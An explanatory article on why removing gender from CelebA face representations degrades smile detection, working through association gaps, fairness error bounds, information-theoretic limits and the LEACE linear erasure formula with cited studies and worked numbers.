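# Why removing gender from face images can damage smile detection

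## The gender and smile labels in CelebA, and what removal means

Attribute removal is a group of machine-learning techniques that delete one property of a person, such as gender, from a photograph or from a model's internal description of it. Developers use it for fairness, so that later decisions cannot depend on the property, and for privacy, so that nobody can infer the property from the data. When the property is correlated with what the model is supposed to predict, deleting it tends to damage the information needed for that prediction.

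CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use heavily for such experiments. The women in it smile more often than the men. A detector that never erred, scoring each photograph 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, would average about 0.53 for women and 0.40 for men, according to the counts that White published in *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016). A common standard for removing gender from a model's description of the photographs requires any score computed linearly from that description to have the same average for men and women. The smile score is computed this way, so its two averages must become equal. Some men's scores rise, some women's fall, or smiles become harder to tell from non-smiles overall. The faces themselves have not changed, so the smile scores become less accurate.

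### The dataset and its labels

Ziwei Liu, Ping Luo, Xiaogang Wang and Xiaoou Tang released CelebA in 2015 to support research on facial attributes. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, about twenty per person. Each image has 40 binary labels, such as smiling, eyeglasses, pointy nose and "attractive". Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that the dataset's makers said only that "a professional labeling company" produced the labels, without describing the procedure or estimating its accuracy.

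The "Male" label therefore records what an annotator thought from looking at a picture. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) audited a smile classifier trained on CelebA but chose not to manipulate the Male label. They objected that the labeling scheme treats gender as binary and visually obvious, and that a collection of celebrities shows only a narrow range of gender expression. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) reads the label as gender expression and acknowledges that this is not binary either, but uses the label unchanged. Most work on the dataset also does so, and "men" and "women" in this literature refer to the label's two values.

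Within those limits, the label is consistent. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images, and they disagreed on Male for 23. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicates, which are copies of the same face picture with different brightness or other edits. CelebA's own Male labels contradict each other in 12 of those pairs, which by their measure makes Male the most consistent of the 40 labels. A closer audit found errors in 4.2% of the images labelled male and in 0.18% of the rest. These figures concern agreement about appearance and don't show how the people in the photographs would describe themselves.

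The smile label is less reliable. The two annotators disagreed on 141 of the 1,000 images, and CelebA's smile labels conflict in 196 of the duplicate pairs, though Smiling is still among the twelve most consistent labels across duplicates. Wu and colleagues give no error rate for Smiling because they audited only labels on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. A rough human check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) put the accuracy of all CelebA labels together at 85%.

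Classifiers still learn the smiling label well. In *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary classifier with no fairness correction reached 92.29% accuracy on smiling, compared with 80.13% on "attractive". Its output therefore matches CelebA's smile labels more often than two people agree with each other (about 86%). Presumably the labelling company followed its own convention for what counts as a smile, and the classifier learned it. When a removal method lowers accuracy by a point or two, the loss may be real but still smaller than how much people reasonably disagree about whether somebody is smiling.

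### The association gap

White counted how the two labels fall together. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| | Male | Not male | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |
| Share of all images | 42% | 58% | 100% |
| Smiling rate within the group | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Men smile in 17 of every 42 images and women in 31 of every 58. (White's caption gives the two smiling rates as 42% and 58%, but those are the groups' shares of the dataset.) The difference between the rates is the association gap, written β:

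β = P(smiling | male) − P(smiling | not male) = 0.40 − 0.53 ≈ −0.13

The minus sign means that the target is rarer among men. White rounded the percentages to whole numbers, and that rounding alone allows a gap anywhere from −0.11 to −0.15, so a second route is useful. Liu and colleagues report φ, a correlation coefficient for pairs of yes/no labels, of 0.1384 between smiling and male. If p is the share of male images and q the share of smiling ones, the two measures are related by

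|β| = φ × √( q(1 − q) / p(1 − p) )

and with p = 0.42 and q = 0.48 the square root is about 1.01. That gives a gap of −0.14, taking the sign from White's table. The conversion can be checked on a different label. For "attractive" and male, φ is 0.3944, which converts to a gap of 0.40 in size. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) counted that pair directly, in a training split of 182,599 images, and found that 27.93% of men and 67.91% of women carry the "attractive" label: again 0.40. The male share holds up too. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017) used 65,160 images of men and 92,190 of women from CelebA for training, which is 41% male.

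A gap of this size is real but modest. Always guessing that a CelebA face is not smiling is right in 52% of cases. Guessing "smiling" for women and "not smiling" for men is right in 56%. Knowing whether a face is smiling does not change the best guess about gender, because women are the majority among smiling faces and, narrowly, among unsmiling ones.

### Where the gap may come from

White did not expect the gap and attributed it to sampling bias, in contrast to pairs such as heavy makeup and lipstick, which also go together outside the dataset. The contrast is probably too sharp, because psychologists had documented a difference in smiling long before CelebA existed. *The Contingent Smile*, a meta-analysis by LaFrance, Hecht and Paluck (2003), concluded that men tend to smile less than women, to a degree that depends on "rules and roles" and varies with culture, age and other factors. A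 later review by Fischer and LaFrance, *What Drives the Smile and the Tear*, reached much the same conclusion and names gender-specific norms as one of the factors.

Celebrities in front of a camera follow norms of this kind, so we should expect some gap even in a perfectly fair sample of their photographs, though not necessarily one of 13 points. If the difference depends on the occasion, the gap in celebrity photographs may not match the gap in passport photographs or security footage. Selection can also add to the gap, since a photographer keeps only some frames, an editor publishes fewer, and a dataset scraped from the web draws on what is online. White's explanation and the psychological one are compatible, and the two-by-two table alone can't show how much of the gap each accounts for.

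The remaining possible explanation for the gap is labelling, but random errors cannot create a gap. If annotators flip a fraction e of the smile labels at random, regardless of gender, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e), so the errors shrink it. If CelebA's annotators were about as unreliable as the two whom Wu and colleagues employed, and their errors were independent, then 141 disagreements in 1,000 imply an e of about 0.08, and an observed gap of −0.13 would correspond to a true gap of about −0.15.

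Annotators would enlarge the gap only if they held men and women to different standards, for instance by counting a faint smile on a woman's face but not on a man's. To account for this kind of problem, *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* sorts CelebA's labels into inconsistent ones, ones that depend on gender expression, and ones that do not. It adds that a label of the last kind can still correlate with gender. For example, earrings are much more common in images labelled not male, without any double standard in the labelling. The same could be true of smiling, but the disagreement counts cannot confirm this because they combine men and women.

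The calculation for removing gender is the same whatever caused the gap, but the cause is relevant to whether a smile detector should use the association between gender and smiling.

### Stronger and weaker pairs

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured β for 85 pairs of CelebA labels that they had chosen before their main experiment. The gap is smaller than about 0.026 in size for a third of the pairs and above 0.11 for another third. Smiling and male would be just inside the top third, next to bangs and male.

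| Target | Attribute to remove | β | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.684 | He and colleagues |
| Smiling | Mouth open | 0.52 | computed from White |
| Attractive | Male | −0.40 | *Through a fair looking-glass* |
| Smiling | Male | −0.13 | computed from White |
| Bangs | Male | −0.119 | He and colleagues |
| Mouth slightly open | Male | −0.099 | He and colleagues |

Labels that reflect how men and women groom themselves, such as lipstick, are among those most strongly associated with the male label. Liu and colleagues report a φ of 0.5222 between "no beard" and male, nearly four times the value for smiling and male.

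The 0.684 between "high cheekbones" and smiling, at the top of the table, may partly reflect one property labelled under two names. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 of 1,000 images, about as often as if they had tossed coins. Yet CelebA's own labels for it conflict in only 343 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs, so the labelling company must have applied some rule fairly consistently. Because a smile lifts the cheeks, that rule may have been close to asking whether the person is smiling. If so, removing "high cheekbones" is nearly the same as removing smiling.

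By contrast, people agree very well about whether a mouth is open (17 disagreements in 1,000), but the audit by Wu and colleagues found that about 21% of the images CelebA labels as not open are mislabeled, against 1.6% of those it labels as open. (Their abstract swaps the two figures, but the audit counts match the rest of the text.) This error affects both gaps in the table that involve the mouth, so they are good enough for ranking pairs but not for much more.

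### Representations, probes and removal

A modern image model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, that other programs can use in place of the picture. The four general-purpose models that He and colleagues ran on CelebA produce 768 numbers per face. A smile detector can be a very small program that reads those numbers.

Researchers test what a representation contains by training a small classifier, called a probe, on it. White built a very simple probe by subtracting the average representation of all unsmiling faces from the average of all smiling ones. The result is a direction, and a new face's smile score is how far its representation points that way. This method classified smiling with 87% accuracy on one generative model and 68% on another. For the male label, it reached 81% and 80%. The smile direction also captures some gender, because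 women make up 65% of the smiling images and 52% of the unsmiling ones. When White used it to remove smiles, the faces came out looking more male.

Removal, or erasure, means changing the image or the representation until a probe can no longer predict the sensitive attribute from it. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* alters face photographs and tests them against a commercial gender classifier and a commercial face matcher. Work by He and colleagues studies removal from the representation, the list of numbers that describes each face. The owner of the data fits a formula once, on faces with known labels, and applies it to every list before passing it on.

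How thorough the removal is depends on which probes have to fail. The weakest standard in wide use is linear guardedness, which requires that no linear probe (one that adds up the numbers with fixed weights) predict gender better than making the same guess for every face. This holds exactly when the average representation of men equals the average representation of women. The smile detector example at the start uses this standard, since equal average representations force equal averages on every linear score. A small neural network may still recover gender from patterns that the averages do not show. The guarantee is also exact only for the faces used for fitting, and holds approximately on new ones.

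The target loss is the fall in smile-detection performance when gender is removed. Researchers measure it in accuracy or in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen smiling face gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsmiling one, with 0.5 for pure guessing. In CelebA, about half of these pairs are cross-group pairs, in which the two faces differ in gender. White's table implies that 31% of all pairs contain a smiling woman and an unsmiling man, and 18% a smiling man and an unsmiling woman. Cross-group pairs deserve separate attention because a removal method that only shifts men's scores relative to women's changes these comparisons and leaves same-gender ones unchanged.

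### Two meanings of fair

Fairness research defines a fair detector in several ways, two of which matter here. Demographic parity holds when predictions are independent of gender, so the detector reports a smile for the same share of men as of women. Equalized odds holds when predictions are independent of gender among people with the same true label. The detector then recognizes the same share of smiling men as of smiling women, and it wrongly reports a smile equally often for unsmiling men and women.

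Uncorrected classifiers miss the second criterion by very different amounts depending on the target. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the uncorrected smile classifier's detection rates for smiling men and smiling women differed by 3.6 percentage points. For "attractive", which has a gap of −0.40, the difference was 30 points.

Removing gender from a representation promotes the first criterion, demographic parity, whether or not the developer has chosen it. If nothing in the representation depends on gender, no prediction computed from it can either, including a smile prediction. Linear guardedness is a weaker version of this requirement, applied to averages, which He and colleagues call the linear analogue of demographic parity. To pursue equalized odds instead, a developer would equalize the representations of men and women separately among smiling faces and among unsmiling ones.

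On CelebA, even a detector that makes no mistakes can't satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity. It satisfies equalized odds, but it detects a smile in 40% of men and 53% of women, so it misses demographic parity by 13 points.

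## The loss that no removal method can avoid

Men and women in CelebA smile at different rates, so every smile detector that satisfies demographic parity makes mistakes. Any detector that reads only a representation R' from which gender has been completely removed satisfies demographic parity, so it makes mistakes whatever the removal method. Complete removal here means independence: R' takes each of its values equally often among men and among women, which is a stricter condition than linear guardedness. White's table is enough to calculate the smallest possible number of mistakes.

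### The smallest possible number of mistakes

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derived the bound in a few lines. Suppose that the detector reports a smile for a share c of the men and for the same share c of the women. According to the labels, 40.5% of the men are smiling. If c is 50%, the detector reports 9.5 percentage points too many smiles among men, so it is wrong about at least 9.5% of them. The same reasoning applies to the women, of whom 53.4% are smiling:

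error among men ≥ |c − 0.405|

error among women ≥ |0.534 − c|

Whatever c is, the two distances add up to at least the distance between 0.405 and 0.534, which is the size of the association gap:

error among men + error among women ≥ |β| ≈ 0.13

At least one group therefore has an error rate of 6.5% or more. The overall error rate is 0.42 times the men's rate plus 0.58 times the women's, so it is lowest when all the mistakes fall on men, the smaller group. The detector is then right about every woman and wrongly reports a smile for 13% of the men, so the overall error rate is 0.42 × 0.13, or about 5.4%. (Because the figures in White's table are rounded, the minimum could be anywhere from 4.6% to 6.3%.) If each group's error rate is 6.5% instead, the overall rate rises to 6.5%.

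A developer who looks only at overall error will tend to concentrate the mistakes in the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can be small even when the error for a minority is large. If men made up only 5% of the photographs and the gap between men and women stayed the same, the lowest possible overall error would be 0.65%, but the detector that achieved it would still misjudge 13% of the men.

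If parity only has to be approximate, so that the detector's smile rates for men and women may differ by up to δ, the same argument shows that the sum of errors is at least |β| − δ. Allowing a difference of 5 points lowers the minimum overall error from 5.4% to about 3.3%, and allowing the full 13 points lowers it to zero.

### A representation that reaches the minimum

Zhao and Gordon show that their bound is tight using an extreme case in which the target and the sensitive attribute coincide. For smiling and gender, a representation of a single number between 0 and 1 also reaches the bound. The removal program draws this number at random from 0 to 0.595 for an unsmiling man and from 0.595 to 1 for a smiling man. For women, the boundary is 0.466 instead of 0.595.

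| Value of R' | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.466 | not smiling | not smiling |
| 0.466 to 0.595 | not smiling | smiling |
| 0.595 to 1 | smiling | smiling |

Because 59.5% of the men are unsmiling, the men's numbers spread evenly over the whole range. The women's do too, so the number alone gives no information about gender. It works like a rank within each gender. For example, a smiling woman and an unsmiling man who both score 0.5 are each in the middle of their own group.

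A reader who does not know the gender can still tell for 87% of people whether they are smiling. The other 13% have values in the middle band, where every woman smiles and no man does. Women are 58% of that band, so the best guess there is "smiling", which is wrong for the men. Those men make up 0.42 × 0.13 of all faces, which is the same 5.4% minimum as before.

A classifier that is also given the gender applies the right boundary and recovers every smile. So this removal has not destroyed any information about smiling, but it has made some of that information unusable without the gender. Giving the classifier the gender would restore the accuracy, but it would also restore the 13-point difference in smile rates, which defeats the purpose if the developer wanted demographic parity.

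The same loss lowers accuracy by 5.4 points but AUROC by less than one point, to 0.992. Every same-gender pair keeps its correct order, and so does every pair of a smiling man and an unsmiling woman. Only pairs of a smiling woman and an unsmiling man are ever misordered, and the AUROC within those pairs is 0.974.

The example shows what is possible in principle. Building such a number requires knowing both labels, which a real removal program has to infer from the photograph.

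### The same loss in bits

Information theory gives another measure. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether a face is smiling. Because 48% of faces are smiling, it is 0.999 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. The mutual information I(R';Y) is how much seeing R' reduces that uncertainty. Knowing a person's gender, A, reduces it very little, to H(Y|A) = 0.987 bits, so I(Y;A) is about 0.012 bits.

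If R' is independent of gender, then

I(R';Y) ≤ I(R';Y,A) = I(R';A) + I(R';Y|A) = I(R';Y|A) ≤ H(Y|A) = H(Y) − I(Y;A)

The first step holds because R' carries at least as much information about smile and gender together as about the smile alone. The chain rule splits that joint information into two terms, and independence makes the first of them zero. The last inequality holds because R' cannot remove more uncertainty about the smile than remains once gender is known. *MaSS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version, in which R' may reveal up to m bits about the sensitive attribute and the limit rises to H(Y|A) + m. In its example, a program that hides people's age in photographs has to lose some information about hair color, because gray hair would reveal their age.

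Taken at face value, the bound suggests that complete removal of gender costs only 0.012 of 0.999 bits, about 1% of the smile information. That is too optimistic. Keeping track of what the two inequalities drop gives an exact equation:

I(R';Y) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|R',A) − I(R';A|Y)

The bound is reached only when both subtracted terms are zero. The term H(Y|R',A) is zero when R' and gender together determine the smile, as in the threshold example. The term I(R';A|Y) is zero only when R' reveals nothing about gender among smiling faces or among unsmiling ones. The threshold example fails this second condition, because a smiling face with a value in the middle band must be a woman's, and an unsmiling one must be a man's. Such faces make up 24% of smiling women and 22% of unsmiling men.

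No informative representation can avoid this problem. For any set of values of R', let s₁ be the share of smiling faces whose value falls in the set and s₀ the share of unsmiling ones. If R' doesn't depend on gender once the smile is known, its value falls in the set for 0.405 s₁ + 0.595 s₀ of the men and 0.534 s₁ + 0.466 s₀ of the women. These shares differ by 0.13 × (s₁ − s₀). If R' is also independent of gender overall, they must be equal, so s₁ must equal s₀ for every set of values. R' then has the same distribution for smiling and unsmiling faces and is useless for detecting smiles. He and colleagues state this result for any associated pair of binary labels and also prove a linear counterpart for averages.

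The exact limit follows from a short calculation. Because R' is independent of gender, the people who share any one value are 42% men and 58% women. Where the women smile and the men do not, the reader faces the uncertainty of a 42/58 split, H(A) = 0.98 bits. Smiling is 13 points more common among women, so such disagreement has to cover at least 13% of the values. Spreading it thinly over more values only adds uncertainty, because entropy is a concave function. Hence

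I(R';Y) ≤ H(Y) − |β| × H(A) ≈ 0.999 − 0.127 = 0.872 bits

The threshold example reaches this limit exactly. The unavoidable loss is thus 0.127 bits, about ten times what the simpler bound suggests.

For weak associations, the mutual information I(Y;A) shrinks with the square of β, while the forced errors shrink only in proportion to β. Halving β leaves a quarter of the mutual information but half of the errors. Removing a correlation that looks negligible can therefore still noticeably reduce accuracy. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, a 2025 work on image editing, treats smiling, male and young as independent in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of the dataset, because their correlations are weak. That assumption may be harmless for editing, but a correlation of 0.14 between smiling and male is enough to force errors on one face in twenty when gender is removed.

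*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar bound for everything a representation contains, showing that an erased version can share at most H(R|A) bits with the original R. Unlike the bound for smiles, this one can be reached under the paper's assumptions if the two groups' distributions are the same up to relabelling. The method pairs each value found among men with an equally common value found among women and gives both the same new code. When all values are equally common, any such pairing preserves the same total amount of information, whether it matches smiling men with smiling women as far as possible or with unsmiling women. But matching them with unsmiling women makes smiles much harder to detect from the new code without knowing gender. A removal method can therefore be optimal for the representation as a whole and still lose far more information about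 smiles than necessary.

### Lipstick and other strongly associated labels

*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.789 between wearing lipstick and being male over all 202,599 images. Converting this correlation into an association gap requires the share of faces with lipstick. But because 42% of the faces are men, a correlation this strong is possible only if that share is between 46% and 69%, which puts the gap between −0.74 and −0.80. The table applies the bounds to three targets, with gender as the attribute to remove.

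| Target | β | Error in the worse-off group, at least | Error over all faces, at least | Target information lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | −0.13 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.13 bits |
| Attractive | −0.40 | 20% | 17% | 0.39 bits |
| Lipstick | −0.74 to −0.80 | 37–40% | 31–34% | 0.73–0.78 bits |

A lipstick detector that satisfies demographic parity is thus wrong about nearly a third of all faces even in the best case, where it recognizes lipstick perfectly on women but wrongly reports it on at least 74% of the men. Because lipstick and gender are so strongly associated, even a better algorithm can't remove gender without losing much of the information about lipstick.

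### Why equalized odds does not force a loss

The losses in the table come from requiring full independence. A perfect detector of lipstick or smiling satisfies equalized odds whatever the size of β. It also satisfies accuracy parity, which requires only that the groups have equal error rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates the bound for demographic parity, then considers accuracy parity as an alternative for this reason.

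No useful detector can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity when men and women smile at different rates. Suppose a detector recognizes a share t of the smiles and wrongly reports a smile for a share f of the unsmiling faces, with the same t and f for men and women, so that it satisfies equalized odds. The smile rates it reports for the two groups then differ by (t − f) × 0.13, where 0.13 is the gap between their true smile rates. With t = 0.92 and f = 0.08, the difference is 11 points. It approaches the full 13 points as the detector improves, and it disappears only if t equals f, in which case the detector reports smiles as often on unsmiling faces as on smiling ones.

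### What a useful representation has to reveal

The bound from *MaSS* also implies that a representation that keeps all the information about smiling must reveal at least I(Y;A), or 0.012 bits, about gender. The smile label alone reveals exactly that much. Removing those 0.012 bits to make the representation completely independent of gender causes an error rate of at least 5.4%.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the purpose. The last 0.012 bits hardly matter for privacy, since the smile label alone does not improve the best guess about gender, but they matter a great deal for demographic parity because they correspond to the 13-point difference in smile rates. For lipstick, the privacy risk is large too, because an observer who knows only the lipstick label can guess gender correctly in 88–90% of cases.

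In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call this the fundamental leakage of a task, meaning whatever anyone can infer from the task label itself. They study users who send a representation of their data to a service provider and want it to serve only one task. If the provider can read the label from the representation, it can also infer everything that the label implies. Stadler and colleagues therefore ask whether a representation could reveal nothing more than that.

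If every possible input leaves some uncertainty about its label, then any useful representation also reveals some attribute beyond what the label reveals. The extra advantage in guessing that attribute is at least as large as the representation's usefulness for the task, when both are measured as the factor of improvement over a baseline guess. For example, a smile detector with 92% accuracy improves on always guessing "not smiling", which is right 52% of the time, by a factor of about 1.8.

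The attribute in the theorem could be something other than gender, even something as harmless as the detector's prediction for the photograph, which sometimes differs from the label. A representation might pass every test for gender and still violate the least-privilege principle through such an attribute.

The condition about uncertainty also matters. Stadler and colleagues say it is realistic for smiling, and the two annotators employed by Wu and colleagues did disagree about 14% of the faces. But the condition has to hold for every photograph, even one of a broad grin. Chen and colleagues assume the opposite, that the photograph fully determines each label. In that case, the label itself is a representation that satisfies the principle perfectly. CelebA probably lies in between, with many clear faces and a minority of doubtful ones.

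### Limits for detectors that make mistakes anyway

The 5.4% is a minimum for the total error and is not added to the errors a detector already makes. The uncorrected smile classifier of Liu and colleagues misclassifies 7.7% of faces, which is already above the minimum, so the minimum alone does not show how much its error would have to rise.

For that, a developer needs to know how uncertain the detector is about each face. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, start from a known result about detectors that estimate a probability of smiling. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule reports a smile whenever the probability is at least 0.5. Under demographic parity, the most accurate rule is the same except that each group gets its own threshold:

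threshold for men = 1/2 + λ / (2 × 0.42)

threshold for women = 1/2 − λ / (2 × 0.58)

The number λ sets the strength of the correction and is negative when the detector labels too few men as smiling. With λ = −0.1, the thresholds become 0.38 for men and 0.59 for women. The men's threshold moves further because there are fewer men, so a change in their smile rate affects fewer faces.

An imperfect detector can lose less accuracy than a perfect one because some of its answers can be changed on faces it is unsure about. Reporting a smile for a man whose probability of smiling is 0.45 raises the expected error on that face only from 0.45 to 0.55. A perfect detector has no doubtful faces, so every changed answer turns a correct result into a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues use thresholds to estimate the best possible curve of accuracy against fairness from the probabilities and group labels,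 without the images. They tested the method on synthetic data, the CIFAR-10H images and the Adult dataset, but not on faces.

In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) estimated curves of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on CelebA, distinguishing two limits. The label-space limit applies to an imaginary detector that knows the true labels, so the limit depends only on how often each combination of labels occurs. For smiling and gender under demographic parity, the error bound gives a straight line from 94.6% accuracy with no difference in smile rates to 100% accuracy with a difference of 13 percentage points. The data-space limit applies to detectors that have to learn from the images. To estimate it, they trained an image network with a final stage that rewards dependence on the target and penalizes dependence on the sensitive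 attribute, and repeated this with different penalty weights.

In one experiment, the target was high cheekbones and the sensitive attribute combined gender and age into four groups. The label-space limit for equalized odds stayed close to 100% accuracy however much fairness was required, as the theory predicts, but the limit for demographic parity did not. The data-space limit for equalized odds was about 20 points below the label-space limit when little fairness was required, and about 40 points below when a lot was required. Enforcing equalized odds therefore doesn't have to reduce a perfect detector's accuracy, but it can greatly reduce a real detector's.

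These figures are rough because the method is not guaranteed to find the optimum. On another face dataset, some pretrained models, which had learned from additional data, did better than the estimated data-space limit. Part of the 20-point shortfall may also come from the target label, high cheekbones, since Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on it no more often than chance.

Other measured curves on CelebA show what particular methods have achieved, so the losses in them are only weak evidence of how much accuracy any method must lose. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) plots accuracy against equalized odds, with smiling as one of its targets. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) adds confidence intervals, which help to distinguish a poor method from an unlucky sample. Across CelebA and three other datasets, it classed 35% of one correction method's results as worse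 than necessary. Methods also still differ widely on the same data. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compared whole trade-off curves on CelebA and found that its method's margin over the weakest competitor was more than six times its margin over the strongest.

Experiments on text support the same conclusion. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) removed gender from representations of short biographies while trying to preserve the person's profession. They continued until neural-network probes did little better than always guessing the more common gender. Profession became clearly harder to predict from the representations of BERT, an older language model. With representations from the larger DeepSeek model, and with profession labels available during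 removal, accuracy fell only mildly. The paper concludes that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. However, the labels set a minimum loss that no model can avoid, so the conclusion applies only to the loss above that minimum, which does depend on the representation.

Another of their experiments shows both parts. They varied the association between a message's sentiment and its author's race, inferred from dialect, and found that removal harmed sentiment classification more as the association grew. They attribute this to skewed samples, which give the removal method a distorted estimate of the dependence. But when 80% of the happy messages and 20% of the sad ones come from one group, as in one of their settings, β is 0.6 if the classes are equally large. On data with that skew, independence forces an error rate of at least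 30%, even with a perfect estimate.

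## How linear removal shifts the smile signal

Linear guardedness is a weaker goal than complete independence, so the 5.4% minimum error does not apply to it. Achieving it can still damage smile detection, because making the averages equal for men and women raises men's smile scores relative to women's. The amount of damage depends on the size of the association gap and on how clearly the representation separated smiling from unsmiling faces before the removal.

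### The LEACE formula

Linear guardedness is the condition Cov(R', A) = 0. For a yes/no attribute, the covariance of a coordinate with A is p(1 − p) times the difference between the men's and women's averages, where p is the share of men. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

Many transformations meet it, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the one that changes the representations least. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. Among all affine transformations, which multiply by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change:

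R' = R − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (R − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The operations run from right to left:

1. Centre: subtract the average μ from the representation.
2. Whiten: multiply by Σ^(−1/2), which rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same spread.
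3. Project: find the one direction in which the whitened representation covaries with gender, and keep only the component along it. The matrix P does this.
4. Undo the whitening: multiply by Σ^(1/2), which returns that component to the original units.

Subtracting the result from R leaves R'. (If some coordinates are redundant, Σ has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

For a yes/no attribute, the formula simplifies. Let Â be the best linear guess at A, the one that ordinary least-squares regression computes from R. Then

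R' = R − Cov(R, A) × (Â − p) / Var(Â)

LEACE uses a linear model to estimate how male a face looks, then subtracts from every coordinate the part that rises or falls with that estimate. Because Cov(Â, A) equals Var(Â) in least-squares regression, the covariance of R' with A is exactly zero.

### A representation with two numbers

In a simple example with equally many men and women, two numbers describe each face. The first is gender, +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The second is 1 for a smile and 0 for no smile. The smile rate is 0.405 for men and 0.534 for women, as in CelebA.

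The linear guess at gender is perfect here, since the gender number is part of the representation. LEACE sets that number to 0 for everybody. The smile number averages 0.13 less for men than for women, so LEACE adds 0.065 to every man's value and subtracts 0.065 from every woman's. Both averages are then 0.47. (With CelebA's actual mix of 42% men and 58% women, men would gain 0.075 and women would lose 0.055, which is the same difference of 0.13.)

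Lipstick has a much larger gap. With illustrative rates of 0.01 for men and 0.80 for women, the shift is 0.395 in each direction.

| Face | Value before removal | Smile value after | Lipstick value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman without | 0 | −0.065 | −0.395 |
| Man without | 0 | 0.065 | 0.395 |
| Woman with | 1 | 0.935 | 0.605 |
| Man with | 1 | 1.065 | 1.395 |

The shift does not harm smile detection, because a detector that reports a smile for every value above 0.5 is still right about every face. That also means the detector still fails demographic parity. LEACE has equalized the average smile value between genders, but not the share of faces above a threshold.

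The same threshold also narrowly separates the lipstick values. Before removal, a woman with lipstick and a man without it were a full unit apart. After removal, their values are 0.605 and 0.395, which are 0.21 apart. In general this distance is 1 − |β|, so it is zero only when the target and gender coincide.

Removing gender changes the smile value because the average man and the average woman differ in both gender and smiling, with fewer men smiling. The difference between the averages is (2, −0.13), where the first number is gender and the second is smiling. He et al. similarly split the covariance between any representation and a sensitive attribute into two parts. One part exists among faces with the same target label, and the other arises only because the target is more common in one group. LEACE receives no smile labels, so it removes both parts without distinguishing them.

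Gender can still be predicted from the lipstick values after linear removal. Nearly every man is now at 0.395, close to the common average of 0.405, while the women are well above or well below it. A program that guesses "man" for values near the average and "woman" for the rest would be right for about 99.5% of faces, but no straight-line rule can express that guess. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) describes LEACE as removing the linear signal in the group averages. The paper's own method adds a step that removes the largest differences between the groups' covariances, which include differences in spread like this one, and then continues with a nonlinear method.

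A linear score can still reveal something about gender if the threshold can be chosen freely. In the smile example, guessing "woman" for values below 0 and "man" for the rest is right for 73% of people, because only unsmiling women are below 0. The guarantee covers probes fitted by minimizing a convex loss, such as logistic loss. Such a probe minimizes its loss by giving every face the same score.

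### Noise in the smile value

Real representations record smiles imperfectly, so suppose each smile value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.43. Within each gender, the smile value then separates smiling from unsmiling faces with an AUROC of 0.95. LEACE still shifts the men's values up by 0.065 and the women's down by 0.065, but now some faces are close enough to the threshold for the shift to move them across it.

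If the threshold stays at 0.5, the detector recognizes 91% of smiling men and 84% of smiling women, compared with 88% of both before the shift. It also reports a smile for 16% of unsmiling men and 9% of unsmiling women, compared with 12% of both. Overall, it reports smiles for 46% of men and 49% of women. The difference in reported smile rates falls from about 10 points to 3.5, which brings the detector closer to demographic parity. The difference shrinks because the detector falsely reports more smiles for men and misses more smiles on women, and these errors move it away from equalized odds.

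A fitted detector loses more than this comparison suggests, because without removal it would also use the gender number. Knowing that women smile more often helps a little when a smile is hard to read, so the best linear detector raises women's scores by about 0.10 relative to men's. LEACE replaces that advantage with a disadvantage of 0.13. The AUROC falls from 0.964 to 0.924 for pairs of a smiling woman and an unsmiling man, and rises from 0.931 to 0.969 for pairs of a smiling man and an unsmiling woman.

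### Noise in the gender value

The gender number can be noisy too. White's male direction classified only about 80% of faces correctly. Suppose the gender number still averages +1 for men and −1 for women, but varies with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, so that its sign is right for 84% of people.

With only two numbers per face, there is just one combination, apart from rescaling, whose average is the same for men and women:

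smile value + 0.065 × gender reading

The average shift is therefore the same, but the shift now varies from face to face. A man with a reading of 2 gains 0.13, and a man with a reading of 0 gains nothing. These differences have nothing to do with smiling, and they add noise to comparisons between people of the same gender. A uniform shift would not affect those comparisons.

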